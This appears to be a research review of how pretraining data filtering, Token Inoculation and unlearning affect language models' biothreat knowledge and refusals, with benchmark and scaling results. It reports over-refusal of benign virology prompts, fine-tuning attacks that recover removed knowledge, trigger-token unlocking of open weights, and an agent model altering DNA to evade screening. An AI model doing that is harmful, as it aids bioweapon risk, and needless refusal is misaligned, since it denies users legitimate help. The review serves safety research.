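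The toxicity studies suggest that refusal training might work slightly worse after biothreat data is filtered out, but the medical experiment gives a reason to doubt that they apply to this case. Removing medical tokens roughly doubled refusals of medical questions, which would be surprising if filtering simply failed for propensities. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that toxic words stay familiar after filtering while medical words do not. This fits the result better because it concerns how a model recognises what to refuse.

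Filtering biothreat documents with a blocklist probably falls between the two cases. A news report or a thriller about a stolen virus may contain too few blocked terms for the filter to remove it. A model could learn from such text that releasing a pathogen is wrong and that people refuse to help with it, without learning how to do it. Refusal training could then build on that knowledge, at least for openly malicious requests.

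A biothreat-filtered model can be willing to help but unable to, so experimenters comparing such models should grade willingness and accuracy separately. With a single score for harmful compliance, like the one in the jailbreak tests on Maini's models, a filtered model could appear safe even if it tried to answer every request but got the biology wrong.

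## Experiments that vary how much hazardous biology a model knows

The studies of toxic and medical text leave open whether knowing more about dangerous biology would make a model better at refusing questions about it. Lee and colleagues at the South Korean internet company NAVER tested this by training models to have different amounts of this knowledge and counting their refusals. The models that knew more were somewhat better at distinguishing hazardous questions from harmless ones. Their method, Token Inoculation, deliberately teaches a model the dangerous answers, so it is nearly the opposite of filtering.

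### How Token Inoculation works

The method builds on inoculation prompting, which developers can use when their training examples contain an unwanted behaviour. They add an instruction asking for that behaviour during training and omit the instruction when the model is in use. A toy experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) had only examples of Spanish written in capital letters, but still produced a model that wrote English in capitals. Anthropic's explanation is that if a model already misbehaves when told to, training does not have to make the misbehaviour a default. In its tests, the instructions that elicited the unwanted behaviour most strongly also tended to work best.

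Lee and colleagues replaced the instruction with a special token, a new symbol in the model's vocabulary that initially has no meaning. They further trained finished chat models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, in two stages.

In the first stage, the models continued pretraining on the WMDP team's biothreat proxy papers, in which the researchers had put the token before every sentence that looked hazardous. To find those sentences, they collected 1,000 with terms for laboratory manipulation, such as "plasmid", and 1,000 with clinical terms, such as "patient". A small network turned each sentence into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning, and the difference between the two groups' averages gave a direction to measure against:

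direction = (average of manipulation sentences − average of clinical sentences), scaled to length 1

hazard score = cos(sentence, direction)

They marked every sentence that scored above 0.15, or 40.5% of the collection. The score measures resemblance to laboratory work, not danger. In a paper on treating multiple sclerosis, the marked sentences included a disclosure that two researchers held a patent.

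In the second stage, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 2,000 hazardous questions. Each question appeared twice, once with a refusal and once with the token followed by the hazardous answer. They also included ordinary questions with ordinary answers. A company serving the model to the public never supplies the token, so the model should refuse hazardous questions.

On the 14-billion-parameter model, the two stages lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 79.2% to 17.9%, while the MMLU virology score fell only from 53.6% to 48.2%. With no marking in the first stage, WMDP-Bio fell only to 36.9%. Marking 86% of the sentences lowered WMDP-Bio to 4.1% but also lowered the virology score to 24.3%, so imprecise marking harms general virology knowledge much as an imprecise filter does.

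### Against refusal training and unlearning

The most informative comparison is with plain refusal training, which used the same refusals and ordinary examples but left out the hazardous answers. Lee and colleagues also tested unlearning methods, including RMU, which scrambles a model's internal processing of the target text, and NPO, which trains a model to find that text improbable. They removed the answer options so that the models had to write their own answers, which language models then graded.

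| Treatment of the 14-billion-parameter model | Hazardous: refused | Hazardous: wrong answer | Hazardous: actionable detail | Benign virology: refused | Benign virology: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 56.7% | 45.0% | 0.0% | 34.3% |
| Token Inoculation | 87.9% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 29.5% |
| Plain refusal training | 94.7% | 3.4% | 3.5% | 48.2% | 21.7% |
| RMU | 0.4% | 91.2% | 13.8% | 0.0% | 24.7% |
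| NPO | 0.0% | 97.5% | 16.9% | 0.0% | 5.4% |

Refusal selectivity is 1 − 30.1/87.9 ≈ 0.66 for Token Inoculation and 0.49 for plain refusal training. On the 166 virology questions, the benign refusal rates correspond to 50 and 80 refusals, respectively. That gap is too large to be explained by the choice of questions. But Lee and colleagues trained each model only once for this test, so the gap could reflect variation between training runs. Plain refusal training was the method whose results varied widely between runs in the multiple-choice version.

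The higher selectivity may also come from the model being less ready to refuse overall, just as a shifted threshold could explain the doubled refusals in the medical experiment. If the scores again follow bell curves of equal spread, the refusal rates imply that hazardous and benign questions are 1.66 standard deviations apart for plain refusal training and 1.69 apart for Token Inoculation, which is practically the same. Raising the plainly trained model's threshold until it refused 87.9% of hazardous questions would leave it refusing about 31% of benign ones, almost the same as Token Inoculation's rate.

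The multiple-choice results are better evidence that the model learned to tell the questions apart. On the 166 multiple-choice virology questions, the model given plain refusal training refused 97 and the Token Inoculation model refused 33. Lee and colleagues also ordered the questions along the main axis of variation in each model's activations, which runs roughly from benign virology to hazardous biology. After plain refusal training, the model refused benign questions as readily as hazardous ones at the same point on the axis. After Token Inoculation, it refused nearly all the hazardous questions at the far end, but only about a third of the benign ones there. Moving a threshold along the axis could not produce this difference between questions at the same point.

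Token Inoculation also had the best combined score for safety and usefulness on all five models in the multiple-choice comparison. On Phi-4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.79 and plain refusal training scored 0.76, a difference well within the variation between runs.

The models unlearned with RMU and NPO, by contrast, almost never refused, and some of their many wrong answers still contained usable detail. At least two of the three judging models considered the correct answer actionable for 142 of the questions. On those questions, at least one judge found actionable detail in 38.7% of RMU's replies and 39.4% of NPO's, compared with 8.5% for Token Inoculation and 2.8% for plain refusal training. A developer who cared only about the hazard would therefore pick plain refusal training, since Token Inoculation's advantage is that it answers more benign questions.

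Lee and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice comparison with cybersecurity. Token Inoculation lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on hazardous questions from 49.5% to 10.9%, and its accuracy on ordinary computer-security questions from 83.0% to 69.0%. Because harmless security knowledge is so similar to the hazardous kind, they added nearly 3,000 benign security questions to the fine-tuning to limit over-refusal.

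### The randomised test

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of knowledge, because the plainly trained model also had plenty of hazardous knowledge but lacked practice in giving the answers. To vary the knowledge, Lee and colleagues made some of the answers that followed the token incorrect, setting the share of correct ones at one of five levels between 30% and 100%. They started every run from the same copy of the 14-billion-parameter model that had finished the first stage, and kept the refusals, ordinary examples and training settings the same. They trained five models at each level and excluded one, leaving 24.

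They then gave each model the token and used the model's WMDP-Bio accuracy to measure how much it had retained. Models that retained more refused more selectively when the token was absent (Spearman correlation 0.54, p < 0.01).

Spearman's correlation compares two rankings. One ranks the 24 models by retained knowledge and again by selectivity, and takes the difference d between each model's two ranks. If no models tie,

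ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)), with n = 24.

The rank correlation is 1 when the rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. A value of 0.54 means, roughly, that in a random pair of these models, the one that knew more would also be more selective seven times in ten, compared with five in ten by chance. The square of the correlation, 0.29, is the share of the variation in one ranking that is associated with the other, so most of the variation in selectivity has other causes. With only 24 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

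Models trained with more correct answers tend to be more selective, but the relationship is loose. In an earlier version of their paper, Lee and colleagues reported selectivity between 0.40 and 0.65 for models trained with 30% correct answers, and between 0.55 and 0.70 for those trained with 75% or more. The ranges overlap, so some models in the first group were more selective than some in the second.

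The causal claim is also weaker than one would expect from a randomised experiment. Lee and colleagues controlled the share of correct answers, but the 0.54 is the correlation between selectivity and the knowledge each model retained, which also depends on how its training run happened to go. A run that went badly for some unrelated reason could leave a model both less knowledgeable and less selective. In a version with long written answers and 15 models, they reported both correlations, 0.52 with the share they had set and 0.68 with the knowledge retained, so the share does seem to have an effect. With one-sentence answers, the effect was in the same direction but not significant at the usual threshold. They also excluded the missing model under a rule about its refusal rates, which are used to calculate selectivity, though one model in 25 probably does not account for the whole correlation.

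It is harder to tell what the correlation implies about knowledge. A model trained on the hazardous papers and then on 70% wrong answers about them has received contradictory training, which could by itself make its refusals less precise. Anthropic's finding about strong instructions suggests another explanation, that correct answers make the token a stronger inoculation. In that case, knowledge would help this technique but not necessarily refusal training in general.

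Multiple-choice questions are also an unusual setting for studying refusal. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave two ordinary 8-billion-parameter chat models the WMDP questions with and without the answer options. With the options, the models almost never refused, even on questions they usually refused in open-ended form. The researchers traced this to the instruction to reply with a letter. Lee and colleagues did get refusals in this format because they had trained their models to refuse in it, but these may not behave like refusals in conversation.

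Epifantsev and colleagues also found that whether a model could answer a question correctly did not predict how often it refused the open-ended version. This fits poorly with Lee and colleagues' view that a model refuses according to the answer it would give. It does not refute that view, because Epifantsev and colleagues compared questions put to the same model while Lee and colleagues compared differently trained models, and neither of the two chat models had gone through Token Inoculation.

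### Why none of these models is a filtered model

Lee and colleagues started with models that had all already learned a good deal of hazardous biology. After the full treatment, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 80.4% on WMDP-Bio when the researchers supplied the token, slightly more than before, so it had lost none of that knowledge. The randomised test varied how accurately such models stated what they had read, whereas O'Brien and colleagues varied whether their models had read it at all.

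Lee and colleagues assume that the developer keeps the parameters private and controls the token. Token Inoculation therefore doesn't protect open-weight models, where filtering is most useful, because anyone who downloaded the model could insert the token and get the answers. Typing the token into a question doesn't help a user of the hosted model get hazardous answers, since it raised refusals of hazardous questions from 86.3% to 88.8%. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, it also made the model refuse 99.2% of general questions outside science and technology.

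Searches of the web and a preprint server, which did not include news coverage, found no replication of Token Inoculation and no published reply to it. The criticism so far concerns inoculation prompting. According to *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, even a fixed training prompt with arbitrary wording can keep a behaviour from appearing when the prompt is absent. Token Inoculation's special token is also a fixed marker, so part of its effect may have little to do with hazards. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues found in *Don't Inoculate Everything* that unwanted behaviour can appear under prompts that do not ask for it. If Token Inoculation has the same weakness, an unusual prompt might bring out the hazardous answers without the token.

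*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tests inoculation on two 6.9-billion-parameter models whose pretraining data was curated to encourage good behaviour, and on an unfiltered baseline. The researchers found no measurable interference between inoculation and the curated pretraining, but that data was not curated to remove biology.

### Where knowledge and unfamiliarity conflict

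Rathi and Radford's explanation, that a model can refuse medical questions because it never trained on medical text, seems to contradict the findings above. Their least knowledgeable model refused medical questions most often, while Lee and colleagues' more knowledgeable models refused most precisely. Much of the conflict comes from the benign questions, which were general instructions unrelated to medicine in Rathi and Radford's study and virology questions in Lee and colleagues'. Ignorance may well help a model refuse every question on a subject, but knowledge may help it separate harmful questions from benign ones within that subject.

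The explanations do lead to different predictions for a model trained with a narrow filter that removes only hazardous virology. If models refuse what is unfamiliar, this model should refuse hazardous questions and still answer benign ones, but if selective refusal depends on knowing the answer, it should confuse the two.

Some evidence suggests that models have partly separate ways of refusing. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals for safety with refusals for lack of knowledge, such as when a question concerns something that does not exist. Both shifted the models' activations in similar directions. But a probe trained on safety refusals classified the lack-of-knowledge cases with 80% to 86% accuracy, while a probe trained on lack-of-knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on the safety cases, where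 guessing would score 50%. If a filtered model refuses biothreat questions because they are unfamiliar, unfamiliarity may be a poor guide to which questions are dangerous. The parallel is uncertain, though, because a question about an invented person differs from one about a real branch of science missing from the training data.

Both explanations could hold, at different levels of knowledge. A model that has never encountered a hazard may refuse because the hazard is unfamiliar, and a model that knows it well may refuse because it recognises it, while a model that knows only a little may refuse less reliably than either. This is conjecture, and Lee and colleagues' models are all towards the knowledgeable end of this range. Researchers could test this by training EleutherAI's filtered models on the missing papers in stages and giving the model at each stage the same refusal training. This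 would vary knowledge without teaching any falsehoods.

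## Refusal in released models whose developers report filtering

EleutherAI's biothreat-filtered models had 6.9 billion parameters and no refusal training. Companies release much larger models with full safety training, and in 2026 three teams published tests of how such models respond to biology requests. These tests can help show how filtering affects refusal only if the developer discloses what it removed from the pretraining data and testers can observe the model's own refusals.

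Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers filtering, safety training and refusal for Beam, an open-weight model that uses about 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token.

### What Reflection AI removed from Beam's training data

Reflection AI writes in its introduction that it filtered harmful content out of Beam's pretraining data. According to its section on safety filtering, the company removed duplicate text, several categories of personal data, and "not safe for work" material. It lists no filter for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear text, and it leaves harm-specific detection for future training. Beam's filter therefore has more in common with the toxicity filters of earlier studies than with biothreat filters, though someone who read only the introduction could easily miss this.

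The company also built separate filters for science, engineering and mathematics, because commonly used web-quality filters would have discarded 80% to 88% of the tokens in its technical web collections. Those subjects made up 24% of Beam's 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens.

Beam's test scores fit this account. On 107 questions about practical virology, it chose exactly the right set of answers 52% of the time, compared with 21.1% for human experts. On a similar test about human pathogens, it scored 61%, the highest of 13 open-weight models, though the top five were within a point of each other. An effective biothreat filter would probably have lowered both scores. Beam is therefore better evidence about refusal in a model that knows a lot about pathogens than in a filtered one.

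### How the company taught Beam to refuse

Reflection AI trained one copy of Beam's pretrained model on safety and later merged it with another copy trained for reasoning and coding. The first stage of safety training used examples written by a language model, which received the company's safety policy along with a request and produced several replies with their reasoning. A judging model discarded replies that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model then rewrote the reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy. The safety copy trained on these examples without the policy in its prompt, so it had to produce the reasoning itself. Safety examples made up only 1.6% of the data in this stage.

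The model then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training strengthens those that earn a high score. A judging model gave high scores to replies that answered harmless requests, and to replies that refused harmful requests or redirected the conversation. The mixture contained five harmful requests for every harmless one.

Reinforcement learning raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% and lowered answers to harmless ones by 10.5%, relative to the previous stage. The company then merged the two copies by training one model to imitate both, a method called distillation. This lowered refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised answers to harmless ones by 9.9%. A finished model's refusal rate therefore depends on several decisions made late in training that are unrelated to the pretraining data.

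On the company's own tests, which cover many kinds of harm, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones.

### Beam and gpt-oss on biology requests

For biology, Reflection AI used a test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that shares the full set of prompts only on request. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, sorted 542 prompts by experts into three groups:

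- 249 requests on subjects that could contribute to a catastrophe, which a model should refuse for everyone;
- 149 requests about research with both legitimate and dangerous uses, which a model should answer only for verified scientists;
- 144 benign requests, which a model should always answer.

They call the share of prompts a model handles correctly "compliance", so high compliance on the hazardous prompts means the model refused most of them.

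In Reflection AI's run, Beam refused 64.6% of the 398 hazardous prompts and answered 97.2% of the benign ones. Its refusal selectivity (1 − 2.8/64.6) was about 0.96, although it answered more than a third of the hazardous prompts. Among the 13 open-weight models, only Meta's Muse Glimmer refused more, at 77.1%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B refused 61.3%, and no other model refused more than 35.9%.

Marshall and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120B and recorded 47.1%. Both teams used the March 2026 prompts, but they used different judging models and repeated each prompt a different number of times. One of Reflection AI's three judges was gpt-oss-120B itself. The two teams' results for gpt-oss-120B differ by 14 points, which is four times Beam's lead over gpt-oss-120B in Reflection AI's run, so the lead means little.

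Beam's refusals also depended on the kind of task, so a model that usually declines hazardous questions may still carry out hazardous tasks. In one test, Beam worked as an agent that could run programs and search the web over many steps. It had to alter DNA sequences so that a screening program would not recognise them as hazardous. SecureBio's researchers place evading such screening in their most dangerous category, yet the judge classified none of Beam's attempts as refusals.

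### What the three tests count as a refusal

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on requests to design or analyse proteins. Each of its 47 sets of three prompts kept the task the same and changed the target, from a harmless human protein to a protein from a more dangerous organism or a toxin. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 61 routine research tasks based on published work and 46 invented tasks with a hazard hidden in the attached data, such as a file containing a toxin's sequence.

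| Test | What counts as a refusal | Treatment of blocks by the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Marshall and colleagues | A reply without the substance the user asked for, even if it offers general information | Included in the main score |
| Weidener and colleagues | A reply that declines or deflects the request | Included in the main score |
| Wintermute and colleagues | A run in which the agent declines the task | Reported separately |

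Measured refusal depends heavily on how a study counts partial answers. Marshall and colleagues count a partial answer as an answer, whatever warnings come with it, while Weidener and colleagues put partial answers in a separate category. On Weidener and colleagues' most hazardous prompts, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave partial answers to 64.3% and refused 17.0%. The refusal rate alone leaves out the hedged replies, but counting them all as safe would ignore the help they contained.

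Weidener and colleagues also define their main measure in two ways. In their methods, it combines direct refusals with empty or irrelevant replies, but in their results it combines direct refusals with deflections. The difference is small overall, because deflections and empty or irrelevant replies each made up little more than 1% of replies.

The choice of benign prompts affects the results too. Only 60 of SecureBio's 144 benign prompts concern subjects close to the hazard, such as vaccines or the history of bioweapons policy. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 23.7% of the benign prompts, or about 34, and Marshall and colleagues found that these mistaken refusals clustered in those subjects. If all of them were among the 60 prompts, the model refused more than half of that group.

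Tests can give very different results for the same model. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate in RefusalBench, at 94.6%, and refused 91.5% of requests about harmless proteins. In BioTIER, it refused fewer than 30% of the hazardous prompts. The tests cover different subjects, and a company hosting the model might also have blocked requests in one test but not the other.

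### Blocks by the provider

Many companies run separate software that checks a user's request or the model's reply and blocks anything it classifies as dangerous. To the user, a block looks much like a refusal, but it doesn't show whether a model trained on filtered data learned to refuse, because the software would work the same way whether or not the model could recognise a hazard. The company runs this software on its own systems, so someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only what the model itself learned.

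Wintermute and colleagues found that most refusals came from such software. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the provider blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined 4%. How the model would have responded to the blocked tasks is unknown, so its own refusal rate on all the routine tasks could be anything from 4%, if it would have accepted every blocked task, to 44%, if it would have declined them all. Among the tasks that got through, the model declined about 7% (4 ÷ 60), but this probably understates its rate on all the tasks, because the blocked tasks looked the most suspicious.

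A change in the provider's software can also change a model's refusal rate. Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models in May 2026 and again on 2 July. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%. The provider's software produced none of its refusals in the first test and nearly all of them in the second, so the model itself may not have changed. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, and xAI's Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2% to 68.0%.

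The high scores of Anthropic's models raise the same difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led BioTIER, refusing 96.4% of the hazardous prompts, and all four Claude models in RefusalBench refused every request in the most hazardous group. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the Claude models' refusals cited safety policy. Changing the general instructions that precede each request moved the overall refusal rates of the two Claude models they tested by at most 6.7 points, compared with 27 to 87 points for three models from other companies. They therefore attribute the refusals to Anthropic's service as a whole, which may combine the model's training with separate filtering, and their data cannot separate the effects of the two.

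The three tests do not measure the effect of the pretraining filter that Anthropic's researchers tested in 2025, because they do not compare Claude models trained with and without it.

Open-weight models avoid much of the problem if the tester runs the model directly or knows that the host adds no blocks. They also refused less in BioTIER, where gpt-oss-120B had the highest refusal rate of any open-weight model and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest of all 52 models, at 5.6%. The gap of more than 90 percentage points between DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 therefore reflects differences in services as well as in models.

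### The missing unfiltered twin

If a released model whose developer reports filtering biothreat data from its training set refused 60% of hazardous requests without any blocks by the provider, this would show that a filtered model can learn to refuse. Outside testers still could not tell whether filtering had raised or lowered the refusal rate, because they could not compare the model with a matching unfiltered one.

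Another company's model is a poor substitute for the missing baseline because refusal rates vary widely even among one company's models. In BioTIER, GPT-5 refused 73.4% of hazardous prompts and the smaller GPT-5 mini 46.9%. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1%, while the company's larger models of the same generation refused just over 90%. Differences this large could easily hide an effect of filtering.

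Size alone can change how a model balances refusing hazardous requests with answering harmless ones. When Reflection AI gave the same safety training to a model of 100 billion parameters and one of 501 billion, the larger model refused about half as many harmless requests, and its success rate on harmful requests was 3.1% lower.

Undisclosed filters weaken the comparison further. If a researcher compared a model with a declared biothreat filter against one whose developer had filtered without disclosing it, the difference would not show the effect of filtering, because both models were filtered. A declaration such as "we removed harmful content" helps little, as Beam's case shows. To interpret a refusal rate, a researcher would need to know which subjects the developer removed, how much text it removed, and whether later training included that text.

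Knowledge tests could give a clue to an undisclosed filter, but only if testers record refusals separately from wrong answers. Reflection AI did not separate them on its virology and pathogen tests, where it counted every reply without the exact answer as wrong.

Marshall and colleagues recommend filtering text on the subjects they consider most dangerous out of pretraining data and training models to refuse requests about them. They would keep research with legitimate uses available to verified scientists. A developer that followed this advice could use the same three groups of prompts to compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one. The 249 most dangerous prompts would test refusal on subjects the filter removed, and the other groups would show whether refusals spread to subjects it left in.

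## What the results say about larger models and other hazards

EleutherAI's biothreat-filtered models have 6.9 billion parameters, and Reflection AI's Beam has 501 billion. Applying the filtering experiments to a model of Beam's size requires assuming that filtering still keeps knowledge out and that the model still learns to refuse. There is much more evidence on the first assumption than on the second, because three teams have measured how filtering affects knowledge at several model sizes, while Rathi and Radford ran their medical refusal experiment at only one.

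### What a compute slowdown means

Exam scores are a poor way to compare filters across model sizes, because small models do badly on medical exams with or without filtering. Rathi and Radford could not detect the effect of filtering from exam scores in their models below 1.8 billion parameters. To compare sizes, they used the loss on medical research papers, which is lower when a model predicts the text better.

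They then converted differences in loss into differences in compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. They trained unfiltered models of increasing size and plotted medical loss against compute. For each filtered model, they found the point on that curve with the same loss:

compute slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model ÷ compute with which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss

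A slowdown of 30 means the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. Training the filtered model takes no longer than usual.

Small differences in loss can produce very large slowdowns. If the unfiltered loss falls as a power of compute C, so that loss = A × C^(−α), then

compute slowdown = (filtered loss ÷ unfiltered loss)^(1/α)

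With an invented α of 0.05, a loss 20% above the baseline's gives about a 38-fold slowdown, and a loss 56% above it gives about a 7,300-fold slowdown.

Rathi and Radford report that document filtering and token removal both became more effective as their models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At 1.8 billion, document filtering produced a slowdown of around 30 times, and token removal produced one of over 7,000 times.

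These figures can be converted to model sizes because Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. By that rule, the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model of 330 million parameters, and the token-removal model about as well as one of 22 million. Their smallest model had 61 million, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extrapolating below the sizes they trained. The exact number is therefore doubtful, though the gap between the two methods is still large.

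### Filtering up to 5 billion parameters

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. About 99% of the training text was general: educational web pages, code and scientific papers. The rest was specialist text, split equally among virology papers, cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics papers, and code in Lisp, a little-used programming language. At each size, they compared a baseline trained on everything with a model trained only on the general text and the virology papers.

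They used a compute ratio, which is close to a slowdown turned upside down:

compute ratio = baseline training needed to match the filtered model's loss ÷ the baseline's full training

A ratio of 0.7 means that the filtered model predicts the removed material as well as the baseline did 70% of the way through its training. As the models grew, the average ratio for the three removed subjects fell, while the ratios for general text and virology held steady. This matches Rathi and Radford's trend and extends it to subjects other than medicine.

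Roland and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. A small model improves on specialist text mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from any text. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its improvement comes from facts about the specialist subject, which filtering removes from the training data.

The 2-billion and 5-billion-parameter experiments ran only once each, so the trend is less certain at those sizes than at smaller ones. The filter was also mild, because it removed labelled collections of papers and code but did not search the web pages for the same subjects. Rathi and Radford did search web pages, which probably explains part of the difference between their very large slowdowns and the modest effects here. For example, at 200 million parameters, a related method that Roland and colleagues designed to imitate filtering gave a compute ratio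 of 0.69, equivalent to a slowdown of about 1.4 times.

### Whether relearning gets harder

A widening knowledge gap would be less reassuring if an attacker could close it as easily in a large model as in a small one. *DETER* ran its relearning test at four model sizes, counting the tokens of medical papers a model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one. It compared document filtering, token removal, and document filtering combined with gradient ascent, which it calls suppression.

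| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Filtering plus suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

The number of tokens needed to undo document filtering did not rise with model size. About 100,000 tokens, the length of a novel, was enough for the largest model. Suppression became harder to undo with size, although the researchers used a weaker setting for the largest model and pretrained each model only once.

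The token-removal column partly checks a result from Rathi and Radford, whose largest token-removal model needed about nine times as many tokens to relearn as the document-filtered one. Here the ratio was about two. These models were smaller and the filters were different, but token removal may be less resistant to relearning than Rathi and Radford's result suggested.

Roland and colleagues got a more encouraging result. They fine-tuned every filtered model on the same small sample, about half a million tokens from each removed subject, and larger models recovered less of the lost performance. The difference between the two studies' baselines probably explains much of the disagreement. Roland and colleagues' unfiltered model had trained on specialist papers, so filtered models had a large gap to close. The unfiltered model in *DETER* had trained only on web pages, so it was also unfamiliar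 with the form of medical papers. A filtered model could match it partly by learning how such papers are written, without learning all the missing medicine.

O'Brien and colleagues' biothreat experiment fits that reading. Their filtered models still scored below the baseline on WMDP-Bio after fine-tuning on roughly 3,000 times as much text. A model's loss on papers and its accuracy on questions may recover at very different speeds.

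### Why the trend could reverse

Rathi and Radford warn that the benefit of filtering could shrink again in very large models. Such a model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past the filter, or from a handful it finds with a search tool. They call for scaling studies above 7 billion parameters. None of the three studies includes a model above 5 billion, and EleutherAI's biothreat results come from a single model size.

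A filter that misses a constant share of hazardous text lets through more of it as the corpus grows. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 0.1% of a corpus concerns a hazard and the filter catches 98% of it. In the roughly 100 billion tokens that Roland and colleagues used for their largest model, about 2 million hazardous tokens would get through. In a corpus the size of Beam's, nearly 24 trillion tokens, about 480 million would get through, more than O'Brien and colleagues used in their long fine-tuning attack. The leaked text would be scattered through the corpus and much of it might be repetitive, so a model would probably learn less from it than from a concentrated set of papers.

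Developers could respond by setting the filter to remove anything remotely suspicious. Rathi and Radford tried this with models of up to 521 million parameters and found that, with enough scale, even an imprecise classifier could keep medical ability low and other abilities fairly high. But aggressive filters made the models somewhat worse at everything.

Labelling the training text is another difficulty. In the medical experiments, the models that did the labelling were far more capable than the models trained on the text. A company training its most capable model has no stronger model to do this. It may not need one, since recognising a virology paper takes less skill than writing one, but nobody has established how capable the labelling model needs to be.

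### Refusal in larger filtered models

There is no comparable evidence about refusal. Rathi and Radford trained only their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse. The experiments in *DETER* test knowledge and relearning. Roland and colleagues say they do not know the effect of later training, and think instruction tuning could either strengthen or weaken the separation that pretraining created.

Filtering doubled the refusal rate in the medical experiment, but it could not do the same for a much larger model. Lee and colleagues' unfiltered model of 14 billion parameters already refused nearly all hazardous questions after plain refusal training, so filtering could barely raise the rate. At that size, any benefit would have to be something else, such as fewer refusals of benign questions or more reliable refusals when hazardous questions are reworded.

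Two trends suggest that refusal might become easier to teach as models grow. First, the gap between probes on token-filtered and unfiltered models closed with size, so larger models seem to represent the distinction between medical and other text, which refusal training could use. Second, the gap between what models know about the removed subject and what they know about everything else widened with size. If models refuse what is unfamiliar, this should give refusal training a clearer signal, but it would not make refusals more selective.

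A larger model may also recognise danger without specialist knowledge. It will have been trained on more text about wars, poisonings and epidemics, and it should be better at connecting an unfamiliar technical request with the harm that might follow.

Other changes that come with size could make refusal harder. A capable model can work out missing facts from related science, as a small model did in Li, Tang and colleagues' invented world of drugs and side effects. A user might also describe the result they want in everyday words without naming the subject. If the model can reason towards an answer, the request may not seem unfamiliar. Refusal would then depend on the model recognising its own conclusion as dangerous. On Lee and colleagues' account, being able to reach the answer should help it recognise the danger, but on Rathi and Radford's account, it would have lost the cue of unfamiliarity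 that made refusal easy.

Search tools create a different problem, because hazardous text can arrive after the model has accepted the task. For example, a user might make an ordinary request for a summary of recent papers on how a virus spreads between animals, and the fifth paper the model opens might contain a hazardous passage. Refusal training on single questions teaches a model to decide at the start of its reply, and may not teach it to stop halfway. Beam refused most of the hazardous prompts in one test, but attempted a hazardous task when it worked as an agent. A filtered model might handle this situation worse than an unfiltered one, since it would know less about which details in the paper are hazardous.

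### A cheaper way to get matched models

Training a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one at large scale is expensive. Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules for controlling access, but the method could also reduce the cost of this missing comparison.

Each layer of a language model contains a block of parameters that processes each token separately. The researchers keep this core block and add a much smaller module for every sensitive subject. The output of the enlarged layer for an input h is

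output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

where each m is 1 if its module is switched on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module both process the text. Training always updates the virology module but updates the shared parameters, including the core, only some of the time, half the time in the main experiment. Much of what is specific to virology therefore ends up in the virology module. After training, the developer can delete that module or leave it switched off.

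In models of 800 million parameters, switching modules off gave results close to those from separately filtered models. The method needed one training run to cover five combinations of subjects, while filtering needed five. Its results also stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

A researcher could train one such model, copy it, switch off the virology module in one copy and give both copies the same refusal training. Sharing a pretraining run would remove one source of chance variation between the copies. The copy without the module would be an imperfect substitute for a filtered model, because the shared parameters would have learned something from the virology papers. Roland and colleagues did not try refusal training, and fine-tuning the shared parameters might restore some of the virology knowledge.

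### Whether the largest models need filtering

The strongest practical objection to filtering the training data of the largest models is that a narrow filter may leave a capable model able to reconstruct hazardous knowledge from general biology and chemistry, while a broad one may remove so much science that the model is of little use to researchers. A developer could reasonably decide that the lost help with medicine outweighs the reduced risk.

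The experiments give some support to both sides of this argument. O'Brien and colleagues' filters barely affected models' general knowledge, but the exam questions they used would not show whether a model had lost knowledge that working scientists need.

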